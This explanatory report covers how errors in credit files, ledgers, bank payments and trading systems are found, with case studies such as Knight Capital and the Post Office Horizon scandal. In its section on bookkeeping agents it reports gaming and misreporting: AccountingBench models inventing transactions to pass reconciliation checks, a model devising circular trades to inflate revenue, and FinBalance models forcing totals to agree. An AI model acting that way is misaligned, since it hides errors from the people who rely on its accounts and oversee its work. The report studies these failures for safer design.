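Equifax made another coding error in the same month. According to the CFPB, the error duplicated entries for debts in collection that people had already disputed, in 46,400 credit files. Equifax fixed the code on 12 April 2022 but kept removing duplicates until at least November. While doing so, it found 10,000 more duplicates that its systems had created since at least 1 January 2020.

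Some of these older duplicates could therefore have gone unnoticed for 27 to 35 months, or longer if the date marks only how far back Equifax searched. A program could have found them without an outside source by looking for repeated entries within each file. Apparently nobody searched thoroughly until a newer error gave them a reason to, much as Anthropic searched its old test runs only after OpenAI's announcement.

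A check that learned from the data would probably not have helped, because software that started learning in 2021 would have treated the existing duplicates as normal. A fixed rule that the same debt may appear only once in a file avoids this problem, though it can miss a duplicate when two companies describe the same debt differently.

Consumers could also have noticed a repeated debt in their own reports. Equifax handles about 765,000 disputes a month, so disputes should be an effective way to find errors. The CFPB describes several ways in which Equifax made them less effective. Equifax agreed to the CFPB's order without admitting or denying most of the findings in it.

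When a consumer disputed a record, Equifax typically asked the company that had supplied the information whether it was correct. In the vast majority of cases, Equifax accepted the company's answer without review, even when a document from the consumer contradicted it, which in effect meant checking the record against its own source.

Equifax also sorted disputes in a way that made patterns harder to see. It had no category for complaints that a deleted entry had come back, so staff treated each one as a new dispute. If someone disputed the same item more than twice in 90 days without new information, Equifax presumed the later disputes were frivolous. Repeated complaints can be frivolous, but a persistent error would also produce them.

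In bankruptcy disputes, Equifax relied on a vendor's automated search of public records, and before February 2023 it generally did not send the vendor the consumer's documents. The federal courts' own records were available cheaply through PACER, an online system, but Equifax's policies did not provide for staff to check them, even when a consumer's evidence contradicted the vendor's results.

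## Financial reconciliation: how it finds errors and what it misses

Accountants reconcile on a fixed schedule, whether or not there is a dispute, by comparing two records of the same transactions and explaining every difference. The method suits money particularly well because the two sides of a payment usually keep separate records of it.

### One day's entries

In this invented example, a small company starts Thursday 30 April 2026 with $10,000 in both its cash ledger and its bank account. The next morning, a program compares Thursday's ledger entries with the bank statement.

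| Item | Ledger | Bank statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's payment | +$2,400.00 | +$2,400.00 | Match |
| Card sales | +$3,000.00 | +$2,999.40 | Match, within a $1 tolerance |
| Rent | −$1,800.00 | No entry | Timing difference |
| Bank fee | No entry | −$35.00 | Missing from the ledger |
| Payment to a supplier | −$1,250.00 | −$1,520.00 | Break of $270 |
| Closing balance | $12,350.00 | $13,844.40 | Difference of $1,494.40 |

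The difference between the closing balances explains nothing by itself. Matching individual lines splits it into four parts with different causes.

The program needs rules for deciding which lines match. PyStatsV1's *Business Chapter 6*, part of a teaching project, matches entries by transaction number where one exists, and otherwise by amount, date and description. The second method is riskier because if the ledger omits one $500 payment and repeats another, the program may pair the duplicate with the missing payment and report two matches.

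The tolerance keeps staff from spending time on trivial differences. *Transaction Reconciliation*, a guide from the payment company Stripe, also uses a $1 tolerance in its example, where a charge stays "in process" instead of "settled" if the business expected $50 and Stripe processed $45. A tolerance on single items can hide a large total, since 10,000 sales that are each 60 cents short add up to $6,000 without any being flagged. A second limit, on the sum of the small differences, would catch this.

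The rent is a timing difference because the company recorded the payment when it sent the money, and the bank will record it a day later. Fees are another common cause of mismatches. IOFM's *5 Most Common Bank Reconciliation Errors* lists them among the items that appear on bank statements but not in companies' books. A clerk can add the $35 fee to the ledger straight away.

Only the difference of 270 in the supplier payment is still unexplained. Swapping two neighbouring digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine, and 270 is one, so the error may be a digit swap. But the comparison can't show whether someone typed the wrong amount in the ledger or the bank paid the wrong amount, so the clerk needs the supplier's invoice.

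The break now needs an owner and a deadline. The company might give the clerk two days to explain it, then pass it to a supervisor, and after 30 days to the finance director. An ageing report lists open breaks by age, so that a small old one is not overlooked among large new ones. S&W's *CASS 15 safeguarding for payments and e-money firms*, advice from an accountancy firm, recommends a central log with a code for each cause, and automatic alerts for old or large breaks.

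Breaks are also harder to overlook than ordinary alerts because balances carry over from day to day. The $270 will appear in every reconciliation until someone deals with it. By contrast, the spending alert in the yen invoice example went to a dead mailbox, and monitors that learn from recent data can start to treat an error as normal.

### Checks inside a company's own records

Double-entry bookkeeping records each transaction twice, as a debit to one account and an equal credit to another. The bank fee reduces cash by $35 and increases bank charges by $35. If someone enters only one side, total debits no longer equal total credits, and accounting software can reject the entry immediately. This check misses a wrong amount entered on both sides, because the totals still match. The misread yen invoice added $48,000 to both packaging costs and the debt to the supplier.

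With **control totals**, the sender of a batch counts the records and adds up their amounts, and the receiver does the same. If 200 invoices totalling $61,340 leave one system and 199 totalling $61,020 arrive in the next, an invoice for $320 is missing. Some systems also add up the invoice numbers. That sum has no meaning, but it changes if one invoice replaces another for the same amount. Public Health England could have found its missing COVID-19 cases with totals like these. Control totals can reveal errors introduced in transit, but not errors that were already in the records when they were sent.

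In a **three-way match**, a company compares an invoice with the purchase order and the warehouse's record of what arrived before paying it. In the yen case, suppose the order was for 400 boxes at ¥120 each, and the warehouse counted 400 boxes. The agent's record of $48,000 would not match an order for ¥48,000, and the company would have found the error on 2 March instead of 8 April. The program must compare currencies as well as numbers, because if it compared only the numbers, it would find 48,000 on both sides and approve the payment.

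### How often firms must reconcile

If a reconciliation is certain to catch an error, the error can go unnoticed for no longer than the gap between two runs plus the time it takes to complete one. For example, if a company reconciles monthly and needs ten days to close its books, an error on 1 May could go unnoticed until about 10 June. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) describes a Stanford–MIT study in which firms with AI bookkeeping tools finished their month-end close an average of 7.5 days sooner. That would shorten the maximum delay by the same amount. If a run can miss the error, the delay can be longer, as the earlier formula for periodic checks shows.

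Regulators set minimum frequencies where a firm holds other people's money or trades contracts that are hard to value.

| Rule | Comparison | Minimum frequency |
|---|---|---|
| UK client money, internal | Firm's record of what it owes clients, with its own record of the money set aside | Each business day |
| UK client money, external | Firm's records, with those of banks and others holding the money | Monthly |
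| UK payment and e-money firms, since 7 May 2026 | Both of the above | Each "reconciliation day" |
| EU privately traded derivatives | The two parties' records of their contracts | Daily to yearly, depending on the parties and number of contracts |
| US customer reserve, large brokers, since 30 June 2026 | Net cash owed to customers, with the reserve account | Daily, previously weekly |

The Financial Conduct Authority's *CASS 7.15 Records, accounts and reconciliations*, last updated in January 2018, sets out the UK rules for investment firms. For the daily internal check, a firm must use its own ledgers and may not take the values from bank statements. This protects the external check, because a firm that copied its cash book from bank statements could compare the two every month and always find that they agreed. The rule does seem to make the internal check weaker, since both sides come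 from the same firm.

An error that affects both internal records can pass about 20 daily internal checks before a monthly external check exposes it. The FCA therefore advises most firms that transact every day to do the external check every business day too.

The same rules limit the harm from a break while its cause is unknown. If the internal check reveals a shortfall, the firm must pay in the missing money by the end of the day. If the firm can't immediately resolve an external difference, it must assume that the record requiring more client money is correct and cover the gap with its own money, which gives it a financial reason to find the cause. The firm doesn't have to investigate a difference that arises solely from timing, so an error mislabeled as a timing difference could go unnoticed.

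Payment and e-money firms came under similar requirements on 7 May 2026. The FCA's *PS25/12* says the change addresses weaknesses in how these firms protected customers' money. They must now perform internal and external reconciliations at least once each reconciliation day, according to Buckingham Capital Consulting's *FCA Safeguarding Reconciliations 2026*. Under the legal text, reconciliation days exclude weekends and bank holidays (FCA, 2025).

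The EU derivatives law, EMIR, bases how often firms must reconcile on the number of contracts between them, with detailed rules in Delegated Regulation 149/2013. Financial firms, and other companies with large derivative positions, must reconcile every business day if they have at least 500 contracts with a counterparty, weekly for 51 to 499, and quarterly for 50 or fewer. Companies with smaller positions may reconcile quarterly or yearly. Financial firms must also report any dispute over more than €15 million that lasts at least 15 business days, so the law sets a deadline for escalating large breaks.

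In the US, Rule 15c3-3 requires brokers to keep a reserve at least equal to the net cash they owe customers, according to *Protection of Customer Assets* by FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. Brokers whose credits (broadly, the money they owe to customers and other brokers) average $500 million or more must calculate the reserve daily instead of weekly, according to FINRA's notice *Daily Customer and Broker-Dealer Proprietary Account (PAB) Reserve Computations*. The first daily calculation used balances from the close of business on 30 June 2026. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had extended the original deadline of 31 December 2025 by six months, according to its *Daily Computation of Customer and Broker-Dealer Reserve Requirements* (2023).

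Brokers that calculate daily may skip holidays and some of the days next to them, so five days can pass between calculations, for example from Wednesday 25 to Monday 30 November 2026.

The reserve calculation takes customers' balances from the broker's own books, so it is also not strictly a reconciliation. If those balances are wrong, the broker will now set aside the wrong amount every day instead of every week. Calculating more often mainly shortens the time during which the broker has set aside too little for debts it has recorded correctly. Morrison Foerster's *U.S. SEC Extends Compliance Deadline for Recent Amendments* notes that brokers that calculate daily may in return keep a smaller buffer, with a charge of 2% instead of 3% on what customers owe them.

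### Errors that leave the records in agreement

A bank statement is independent evidence of what a company paid, but not of what it owed. If the payment step in the yen example had sent the $48,000, the statement would have matched the ledger exactly despite the error, because the bank would have recorded the amount it was instructed to pay.

Reconciliation can also miss trades that make no economic sense, because both parties' records of them can match. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), a test by Sakana AI and KPMG AZSA, six agents ran a simulated coffee supply chain for 90 days. Under pressure to meet targets, GPT-6 Astra devised circular trades to inflate revenue or profit. The trades needed the rival agent's agreement, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused. Had it agreed, both companies would have recorded the same sales at the same prices, and reconciling their books would have shown no discrepancy.

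Other errors cancel out. If one customer's account is $500 too high and another's is $500 too low, the total is correct. Comparing each account separately exposes both errors, which is why accountants warn against netting. Smith (2021), in *From the Editor's Desk*, a university finance column, describes a bank that charged $1,500 instead of $15. While trying to fix this, the bank charged the $1,500 again, and the error carried over for another month. The bank then refunded the net difference of $2,985, which was the correct amount but matched none of the original entries. Smith argues that the bank should have reversed each wrong charge and posted the $15 separately, so that someone else could follow the corrections.

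Bank reconciliation also misses correct amounts recorded in the wrong category. If an agent records packaging as office equipment, cash falls by the right amount and the reconciliation succeeds, but the spending report is wrong. This may be a common type of agent error. Public Accountant reports a test by the accounting-software company Digits on 17,792 real transactions, in which none of 19 general-purpose models, all from 2025 or earlier, classified more than 70% correctly. In *Can your agent balance these books* (2026), a vendor's account of one agent run on made-up data, the checks proved that the ledger balanced, but the choice of categories still depended on the agent's judgement.

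The most troublesome case is a difference that someone removes without explaining it. A clerk could remove the $270 break by adding a $270 payment to "miscellaneous expenses". Accountants call this a plug. The ledger would then agree with the bank, and no later reconciliation of the two would show the error.

A suspense account is a more transparent temporary solution because it holds amounts that staff cannot yet classify, so the $270 stays visible as an unexplained item. But if nobody reviews the account, the break lasts indefinitely while the main books appear correct. Gains and losses in the account can also offset each other, so a small balance may include many unresolved items. A useful report would list each item and its age.

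### Measuring unexplained balances at Stripe

Stripe handles payments in more than 135 currencies through many internal systems and outside banks. Stripe's *Ledger* describes the system that tracks money as it moves between these systems and banks, using five billion events a day.

The system gives each stage of a payment a temporary account, which should return to zero when the stage is complete. When a customer pays $50 to business A, one event puts $50 into A's temporary account. When Stripe releases the money, a second event should take it out. If that event names business B by mistake, A's account keeps its $50 and B's falls to minus $50. The total is still zero, but a search for temporary accounts with a nonzero balance finds both.

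A missing event also leaves a nonzero balance, unless the whole payment is missing. Stripe therefore checks that every identifier in a source database has a matching event. It also measures how long data take to reach the system and uses past patterns to estimate when they should have arrived.

Each team has scores for these checks. In Stripe's published example, one team scored only 50% on "aging balances" because some problems had persisted. The system creates tickets automatically and shows managers how much money each problem affects. Nobody can delete or alter an old event, so staff must correct an error by reversing the event and reprocessing it, after a review of the likely effects. Staff could still enter a plug, but the system would keep a record of it.

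Stripe says that it fully records and verifies 99.99% of its dollar volume within four days. It processed 300 million payments worth $18.6 billion from one Black Friday to Cyber Monday. The remaining 0.01% of that volume would be $1.86 million, or about 30,000 payments of average size. Because the measure counts dollars, the number of unverified payments could be much larger if most of them were small.

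Errors can also remain after an account is "verified." If a payment enters and leaves the system with the same wrong amount, the temporary account still returns to zero. Staff can also exclude a balance from alerts when they can't control its cause. This makes new problems easier to see, but an excluded balance with no deadline can go unnoticed, much like a forgotten suspense account.

### Agents that do the bookkeeping

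Software companies already offer agents for this work. Anthropic's *Reconcile transactions across your accounts* describes one that matches bank files with ledgers, flags discrepancies and can draft correcting entries. A catalogue in *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) includes agents that clear open items and resolve differences between invoices and goods received. Such agents could make daily reconciliation affordable for companies that now do it monthly, but an agent with permission to clear a discrepancy can also hide it.

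In AccountingBench, a 2025 test by the research company Penrose, models had to close a real software company's books month by month, using a year of its financial data. The company had millions of dollars in revenue, and the models' results were compared with those of human accountants. According to Penrose, as quoted in Public Accountant, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountants' after the first month. Later the balances diverged by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

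The errors built up because each month started from the previous month's books. Models sometimes chose the wrong category, or recorded transactions before they had understood the source data, and then struggled to undo the mistake. Once the books contained several errors, the models became confused and stopped trying to correct them.

The models still passed the reconciliation checks. Penrose's explanation, quoted in a forum thread republished on frontpage, is that some models invented transactions or pulled in unrelated ones until the numbers added up, although their instructions explicitly forbade it. Penrose wrote that the instructions were lost "in the interest of making forward progress". A model had to pass the checks to continue to the next month, and forcing the numbers to match was the easiest way to pass.

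This turned a detectable error into two hidden ones, the original mistake and the false transaction. It also removed the break, which would otherwise have stayed open until it reached a supervisor. Matching line by line would have made it harder to invent transactions than comparing balances, because an invented bank payment would not appear on the statement. It would not have stopped a model from matching a real payment to the wrong invoice.

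AccountingBench covered one company and models that are now well out of date. Results from 2026 are better in some respects, but most come from shorter tasks. *GPT-5.4 tops AI accounting test but errors remain high* (Bacudo, 2026) reported in March that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 77.3%, the best of 19 models, in a test by the accounting-software company DualEntry. According to DualEntry, only 12 of the 101 tasks concerned bank reconciliation and another 12 concerned month-end closing. Each task therefore accounts for about eight percentage points of the score in its group, so a model's reconciliation score could easily be a matter of luck. The tasks are also separate, so they don't show whether errors build up over a year.

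*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found clearer evidence that pressure to balance the books can suppress a warning. It gave six models bundles of invoices, bank statements and other documents from fictional businesses. The models had to write the ledger entries, cite the supporting documents and produce a balance sheet. Of the 710 bundles, 230 contained a planted contradiction, such as an invoice with the wrong total. For those bundles, the correct response was to name the contradiction and leave the balance sheet empty.

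The best model, GPT-5, produced an exactly correct balance sheet for 46% of the ordinary bundles. Some models failed mainly at adding up their entries, which ordinary software can do. DeepSeek Chat's entries implied the correct balance sheet in 47% of cases, but it reported the correct one in only 7%.

Tumpati and colleagues then used such software to give three of the models feedback. It calculated the balance sheet from a model's own entries, listed how far the reported figures differed, and gave the model one chance to revise its answer. Exact balance sheets became 30 to 33 percentage points more common. But the models also became worse at identifying contradictions:

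| Model | Change in contradictions correctly identified | Equivalent number of bundles, out of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −13 points | 3 |
| Qwen 3 235B | −17 points | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −52 points | 12 |

The fall for Gemini 3 Flash could be due to chance, and 23 bundles is a small sample for all three models. The large fall for Claude Haiku 4.5 is harder to attribute to chance. Tumpati and colleagues explain that when a model had missed a contradiction, receiving a list of differences between its totals encouraged it to make the totals agree instead of rereading the documents, even though nobody had asked it to hide anything.

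The three models are relatively small or cheap, and stronger ones may be less affected. But the problem comes partly from how the feedback is designed, which can be changed. An agent should be able to finish with a break still open, and whoever scores it should count an honestly reported open break as a good result. *OfficeTown* (2026) includes a task scored this way. The agent must account for three differences totalling $1,117.50 in customer deposits, card payments and supplier credits, cite its evidence, and leave open any conclusion the records do not support.

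A company can also have one agent find breaks and require someone else to approve the entries that remove them. Wu similarly forbade audits to change what they checked. The approver needs to see the supporting documents, because a plausible correcting entry can rest on the wrong evidence. In a smaller test of Gemini 3 Flash, 52% of the entries with the right account and amount cited the wrong documents. Stronger instructions about citations hardly changed this.

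### Agents whose output is not money

Much of reconciliation doesn't depend on amounts. An agent that answers customers' requests can leave items unaccounted for, as a payment system can, and its operator can find them with the same methods.

| Accounting practice | Equivalent for a customer-service agent | Record needed |
|---|---|---|
| Control total | 400 requests arrived, so there should be 400 outcomes | A count kept outside the agent |
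| Account that returns to zero | Each request ends as resolved, refused or passed to a person | Request log and final status |
| Ageing and escalation | A request open for three days goes to a supervisor | Opening date and owner |
| Matching individual items | Every promised refund has a payment | Payment system |
| Checking the amount against its source | The advice the customer received was correct | Often none until the customer returns |

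The checks in the first three rows need little more than careful record-keeping, and would catch lost, duplicated and abandoned work. Wu's comparison of registered jobs with the scheduler's list was a check of this kind. These checks do not show whether an answer was right, and an agent can satisfy them by marking every request "resolved", just as a bookkeeping agent can satisfy a balance check by entering an unsupported figure that makes the accounts balance. The final status therefore has to come from a record the agent cannot edit, at least for a sample of requests.

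The check in the fourth row, described earlier, compares an agent's claims with the actual state and confirms only that an action took place. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this limit with a fictional trading agent that reads a false headline about the chipmaker NVIDIA and buys shares twice. The agent's own records show 3,000 shares, but the broker's statement shows 2,800. If the firm compares the two records daily, it finds the 200 missing shares within a day. Reconciliation would never find the false headline, because the broker correctly recorded trades that the agent should not have made. To find that error, someone would have to compare the headline with the original news source.

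It is unknown how much even the simpler comparison would help a trading agent. Ren and colleagues found no study that planted faults in an agent's records and then reconciled those records with a broker's or with public blockchain records. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run.

For the last row, the operator often has to create the second record. For example, a person or another agent can answer the same question from the original documents without seeing the first answer. This doubles the work on every item checked, and the answers are not fully independent if they rely on the same documents or come from the same model.

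The operator can also wait for the outcome. A forecast of next month's sales can be compared with the actual sales, and a repair that an agent recommended can be judged by whether it works. The operator can store each prediction with a date on which to check it, and treat an unchecked one as an open item that ages like any other break. This method can't detect an error before the outcome arrives, and some outputs, such as a summary of a meeting that nobody recorded, may never have an outcome to check.

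## How long financial errors have lasted

Fraud investigators and banks often record both when a loss began and when someone discovered it. Their records cover thousands of organisations, many of which already had auditors and reconciled their accounts.

### Fraud and how it came to light

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly surveys its members about people who defraud their own employers. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection, the same as in 2022 and 2024 but down from 18 months in 2016. A third of the frauds lasted six months or less, and 5% lasted more than five years.

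| How the fraud came to light | Median duration |
|---|---|
| Surveillance or monitoring | 6 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 7 months |
| Account reconciliation | 8 months |
| Tip, internal audit, management review, document examination or accident | 12 months |
| Confession | 14 months |
| External audit | 18 months |
| Notice from the police | 24 months |

ACFE suggests that active methods, such as monitoring, can uncover fraud up to four times faster than passive ones, such as waiting for the police. The table is weak evidence for this, because how a fraud is found depends partly on how long it has already lasted. Suppose every company had the same monitor, which caught the obvious frauds within months and missed the rest until an auditor or the police found them. The table would look much the same, even though the monitor had not shortened the longer frauds.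 Some of the groups are also small, with only 34 cases uncovered by surveillance and 32 that came from the police in ACFE's analysis of losses.

Each member described the largest case they had investigated since January 2024. Losses grow with time, so these frauds probably lasted longer than most. However, the survey leaves out undiscovered frauds.

The durations of these frauds are not a direct guide to how long honest errors last, because fraudsters try to avoid detection. Only 11% of the cases involved no concealment. In 39% the fraudster created false paper documents, and in 7% someone forced or altered an account reconciliation. An agent that misreads an invoice doesn't try to hide its error, which should make the error easier to find. But in 84% of cases the fraudster had shown at least one behavioural warning sign, and tips exposed 43% of the frauds. Coworkers won't see such signs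 in an invoice agent, so an honest error could last longer than a fraud of the same size.

Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of 8 months, compared with 14 for managers and 23 for owners and executives. Executives commit different kinds of fraud, which may explain part of the gap, but they also have more power over the records and the people who check them.

### Mistakes and other losses at banks

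Banks' operational losses come from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events, rather than from bad loans or falling markets. They include honest errors as well as fraud. In *Operational and cyber risks in the financial sector*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2020) analysed more than 700,000 such losses at 74 large banks between 2002 and 2017. Staff took an average of 251 days to discover a loss.

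| Type of loss | Average days from occurrence to discovery |
|---|---|
| Disasters | 60 |
| Technology and infrastructure | 77 |
| Fraud by outsiders | 117 |
| Employment, such as injury or discrimination claims | 165 |
| Transaction processing | 254 |
| Fraud involving insiders | 299 |
| Improper business practices, such as mis-selling | 566 |

Transaction processing is the most relevant row for automated workflows. These losses took only 15% less time to discover than insider fraud, even though presumably nobody tried to conceal most of them. Technology failures were discovered much sooner, probably because many of them stop a service people are using.

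A few very old cases may account for much of these averages, as with the lifetimes of Linux bugs. The data also leave out losses below €20,000, including large errors that a bank reversed before they cost anything. This makes the average longer, because many of the omitted errors were caught quickly. Losses that haven't been discovered yet are also missing, which makes the average shorter and is partly why Aldasoro and colleagues ended their data in 2017.

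Losses took an average of 146 days to discover in North America and 403 in Western Europe. Aldasoro and colleagues suggest that supervision may explain some of the regional differences. They scored each region's bank regulation from 0 to 1, and their estimates imply that a 0.1 rise in the score makes an undiscovered loss about 2.4 times as likely to be found at any given moment. That effect seems too large to come from supervision alone.

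After discovering a loss, banks took an average of 184 days to enter it in their accounts. Measuring time to detection by the accounting date would therefore give an average of 435 days instead of 251.

### How far back companies correct their accounts

When a listed company finds a significant error in accounts it has published, it issues a corrected version, called a restatement. The Center for Audit Quality's *Financial Restatement Trends in the United States* covers 5,793 restatements announced between 2013 and 2022. Only 3% involved fraud, so most corrected mistakes or misapplied accounting rules.

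Restatements corrected an average of 1.44 years of accounts, according to *CAQ Report on Financial Statement Restatement Trends*, a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown. The average was 1.60 years for the 1,352 "Big R" restatements, which correct errors serious enough to make the original accounts unreliable. Ideagen's *Financial restatements report*, which uses a different database, gives an average of 438 days, or 1.2 years, for 2023.

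The restated period is only a rough guide to how long an error went unnoticed. If a company makes an error in December 2024 and finds it in June 2025, it may have to restate its accounts for all of 2024, although the error went unnoticed for only six months. If an error affects a single quarter and the company finds it three years later, the restated period is three months.

The Center for Audit Quality's *What ten years of restatement trends tell us* (2024) notes that the average period covered by a restatement fell to a low of 1.05 years, and takes this as a sign that companies' controls are catching errors. In 2022, 46% of restatements affected only unaudited interim results, perhaps because annual audits catch many errors in quarterly figures before they reach the annual accounts.

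Companies' own assessments of their controls gave little warning of accounting errors. Mayer Brown reports that companies generally declared their controls ineffective only after they had announced a restatement. Until then, the assessments gave false reassurance, as Wu's empty checks did.

A new auditor may help expose old errors. The PCAOB, the US regulator of auditors, found in *Financial Restatements and Auditor Turnover* (2025) that just under 30% of Big R restatements followed a change of auditor in the previous year, while 11% of all companies change auditor in an average year. A new auditor did not approve the old figures and has less reason to defend them. But companies with accounting problems may also be more likely to lose their auditors, so the change may not have led to the discovery.

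Restatements fell from 477 in 2024 to 391 in 2025, according to Ideagen. The drop could mean that companies are making fewer errors or that they are finding fewer of them.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Some errors cause ruinous losses long before an audit could find them. Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

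Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the markets. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed new code on the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight and nobody checked the work. The missed server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on, so new orders activated it on that server.

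Power Peg also no longer stopped once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted those shares and had never retested Power Peg. The fault had been dormant for seven years.

From about 8:01 on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. In the 45 minutes after the market opened at 9:30, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

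Knight's senior staff noticed almost at once that a large position was building up in what was in effect a suspense account, which held trades the system could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, which Knight's positions would have passed in about a second at that morning's average rate. But the limit was not connected to anything that could stop the trading, and the monitoring screen did not show the limit or send alerts.

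Staff therefore spent most of the 45 minutes responding to the error rather than detecting it. The account held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where these positions had come from. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have shown the problem within moments. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate control of this kind. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router.

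Knight also had an earlier warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices in the live market. It fixed that problem but did not consider how to stop other systems from sending wrong orders.

### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to send $7.8 million in interest to lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon. It also sent them about $894 million of its own money, enough to repay the entire loan, according to Midpage's case summary *In re Citibank August 11* (2022). Citibank discovered the error the next day.

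The payment had passed a "six-eye" procedure. Armstrong Teasdale's *Multimillion-Dollar Mistake* explains that one person entered the payment, a second verified it and a third gave final approval. Cadwalader's *When Six Eyes Just Aren't Enough* traces the error to Citibank's loan software, which sent every payment out of the bank unless staff overrode that default. Staff had not overridden it correctly for the principal. If all three misunderstood the setting in the same way, the second and third reviews added little protection.

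Citibank would have caught the error before sending the money if it had compared the total with what Revlon had supplied. The lenders' records would have been less useful, although they were independent of Citibank's. Each lender received exactly what Revlon owed it, so a lender that checked the payment against its own books would have found a match.

The lenders had other reasons to suspect a mistake. The loan was not due until 2023, and Revlon's debt was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar because investors doubted that the company could pay. In September 2022 an appeal court ruled that these red flags had given the lenders "constructive notice" of the mistake, as Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) recounts. Constructive notice means that the law treats them as having known, whether or not anyone had noticed.

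The lenders also had little reason to speak up. Citibank recovered about $385 million after asking for its money back, but some lenders kept more than $500 million and defended their right to it in court. An outsider who gains from an error can't be relied on to report it, even if they keep good records.

### An $81 trillion credit

Citigroup, Citibank's parent company, made a much larger error in April 2024, when it credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Gandel and Franklin (2025) reported the error in the Financial Times article *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’*.

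In March, a sanctions check had blocked four payments totaling $280. The bank soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system, so technical staff told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used back-up screen. The amount field on that screen already contained 15 zeros, which the employee failed to delete. A second employee checked the transaction and missed the error.

The bank processed the entry at the start of the next business day. Ninety minutes later, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances, and staff reversed the entry several hours after that. The error went unnoticed for longer than the widely reported 90 minutes, which are counted from posting, because the first employee had entered the wrong amount before the posting date.

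No money left the bank. Citigroup said in a statement quoted in *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025) that it could not have executed a payment of this size and that other controls would have stopped any money from leaving. The amount was more than 500 times the bank's market value, so even a generous upper limit on the input screen would have rejected it. The size also helped the third employee notice the error, since a mistaken entry of $2,800 would hardly have shown in the bank's balances.

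Gandel and Franklin report that Citigroup had ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024 and 13 in 2023. Banks do not have to report near misses to regulators, so most errors they catch quickly never become public. Published cases can therefore make banks look slower at detecting errors than they are.

### The Post Office's Horizon system

The British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. The self-employed subpostmasters who ran most of these branches regularly counted their cash and stock and compared the total with the amount recorded in Horizon. Bugs sometimes caused false shortfalls, which this comparison could reveal within weeks.

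But the comparison could not show which side was wrong. The Post Office generally assumed that Horizon was right and that the subpostmaster had made a mistake or stolen the money. It demanded repayment, ended contracts and brought prosecutions. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases connected with Horizon.

Warnings came from many sources. Alan Bates, who ran a branch in Wales, began to question Horizon's figures in 2000 and lost his contract in 2003. Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Bridlington, called the helpline 91 times about unexplained shortfalls, but the Post Office sued him and won in 2007. Some Fujitsu engineers knew about a bug that affected Falkirk and other branches years before the company fixed it in 2006. The magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009.

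In 2013, Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants hired by the Post Office, described a bug that had affected 14 branches. The Post Office had learned of the bug only when it recurred a year after it first appeared and a subpostmaster reported a shortfall.

The system also made it hard to leave a dispute open. From 2005, subpostmasters could no longer place a disputed amount in a local suspense account. To start the next trading period, they had to make up the shortfall or accept it as a sum to settle with the Post Office. Some declared cash they did not have so they could keep trading, which hid the shortfall and exposed them to charges of false accounting. The models in AccountingBench also invented figures when they had to balance their books before continuing.

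Subpostmasters had their cash counts, but Fujitsu held the detailed electronic records that might have explained a shortfall. Fujitsu staff could also change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not, and subpostmasters could rarely get such evidence.

In December 2019, after Bates and more than 500 others had sued the Post Office, the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so many times. The first branches had begun using Horizon about 20 years earlier. It took that long for the people who noticed the problem to prove their case, but no single bug necessarily went undetected for 20 years. Many subpostmasters recognised within weeks that something was wrong, and Fujitsu knew about some of the bugs. Horizon is an extreme example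 of a gray failure, in which users observe a fault that the system's operator does not acknowledge.

### Why one dispute took 20 years

| Case | Onset | Warning or missed chance | Who noticed | Comparison that shows the error | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | 1 August 2012 | 97 e-mails | Senior staff | Orders sent with orders received | About 89 minutes from the first e-mail, but almost none from the first wrong trades |
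| Revlon payment | 11 August 2020 | Three approvals | Citibank | Money sent with money supplied by Revlon | One day |
| $81 trillion credit | April 2024 | Two staff checks | A third employee | Account balances before and after the entry | 90 minutes from posting |
| Horizon | From 1999 | Complaints, helpline calls and known bugs | Subpostmasters | Cash in the branch with Horizon's total | Often weeks to notice, but about 20 years to prove in court |

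Independent records alone do not explain why some errors lasted longer than others. Subpostmasters could count the cash in their branches, which contradicted Horizon, but the Post Office rejected their evidence for years. Revlon's lenders had a worse record for spotting an error, because their books agreed with Citibank's mistaken payment, yet Citibank found the error in a day without their help.

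One important difference is who bore the cost. Knight and Citibank stood to lose their own money, so they had good reason to accept that they had made a mistake. At the Post Office, subpostmasters paid for the shortfalls, and admitting that Horizon was unreliable would have cast doubt on past prosecutions. The UK's client-money rules create the opposite incentive by making the firm cover any unexplained shortfall.

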